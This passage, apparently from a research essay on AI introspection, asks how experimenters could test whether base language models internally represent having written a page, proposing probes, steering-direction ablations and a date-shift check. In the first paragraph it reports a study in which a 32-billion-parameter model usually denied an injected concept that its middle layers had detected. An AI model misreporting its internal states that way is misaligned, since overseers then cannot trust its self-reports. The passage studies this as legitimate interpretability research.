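A base model's failure to report an injection is limited evidence about what is happening inside it. The model reads the question as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and "yes" may just be a plausible next line. Even a model that can follow the question may not report what its activations contain. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied an earlier injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of having detected it. After the model read a document arguing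 that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A base model could likewise contain a usable representation of a page's origin that rarely shows in its ordinary continuations, so the probe should come before any question about authorship.

### The result that would count for self-location

An authorship probe that passed every test so far would be evidence that the model infers authorship. To test for self-location, the experimenter has to train the probe on a base model's own pages and on pages by other base models, matched in quality and predictability as in the author-swap test. The probe then has to work on new genres and on models that weren't in its training data. A probe trained the same way on a different base model should pick out that model's own pages instead.

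The next step is to test whether the model uses the direction. If it does, removing the direction should eliminate the difference in how often the model generates "I am writing this" after its own pages and after other models' pages. Adding the direction while the model processes another model's page should make that statement more common, without a similar rise in "a language model wrote this" or in stories about robots.

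Even then, the direction might only trigger a sentence. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow large enough. The rule could be very accurate without representing the activations as its own. A similar rule could print "I am writing this" whenever a page closely matched the model's predictions. By definition, self-location also has to affect the model's predictions, so a direction that represents it should affect more than that sentence.

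One possible check uses dates. A model writing a page now must be writing after its training data ended, but base models usually assign texts dates within the period their data cover. Adding the direction should therefore make the model predict a later date, even on a page that doesn't mention AI or authorship. A direction for machine writing in general should also shift the date later, because any language model's text is likely to be recent, but the shift should be smaller.

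None of these studies obtained such a result in a base model. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction that a chat model uses when it says it wrote a text. But the model could hardly tell its own texts from other chat models' once they were the same length, and its base version did not use the direction. In a result more specific to a model's own text, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that when a chat model read its own replies, it represented surprise and entropy along almost entirely different directions than when it read another model's replies in the same format. But the other replies came from a much smaller model, so the difference could reflect style or quality, and nobody has shown that it leads the chat model to treat itself as the writer. In base models, tests so far of self-recognition and of detecting injected concepts have been negative.
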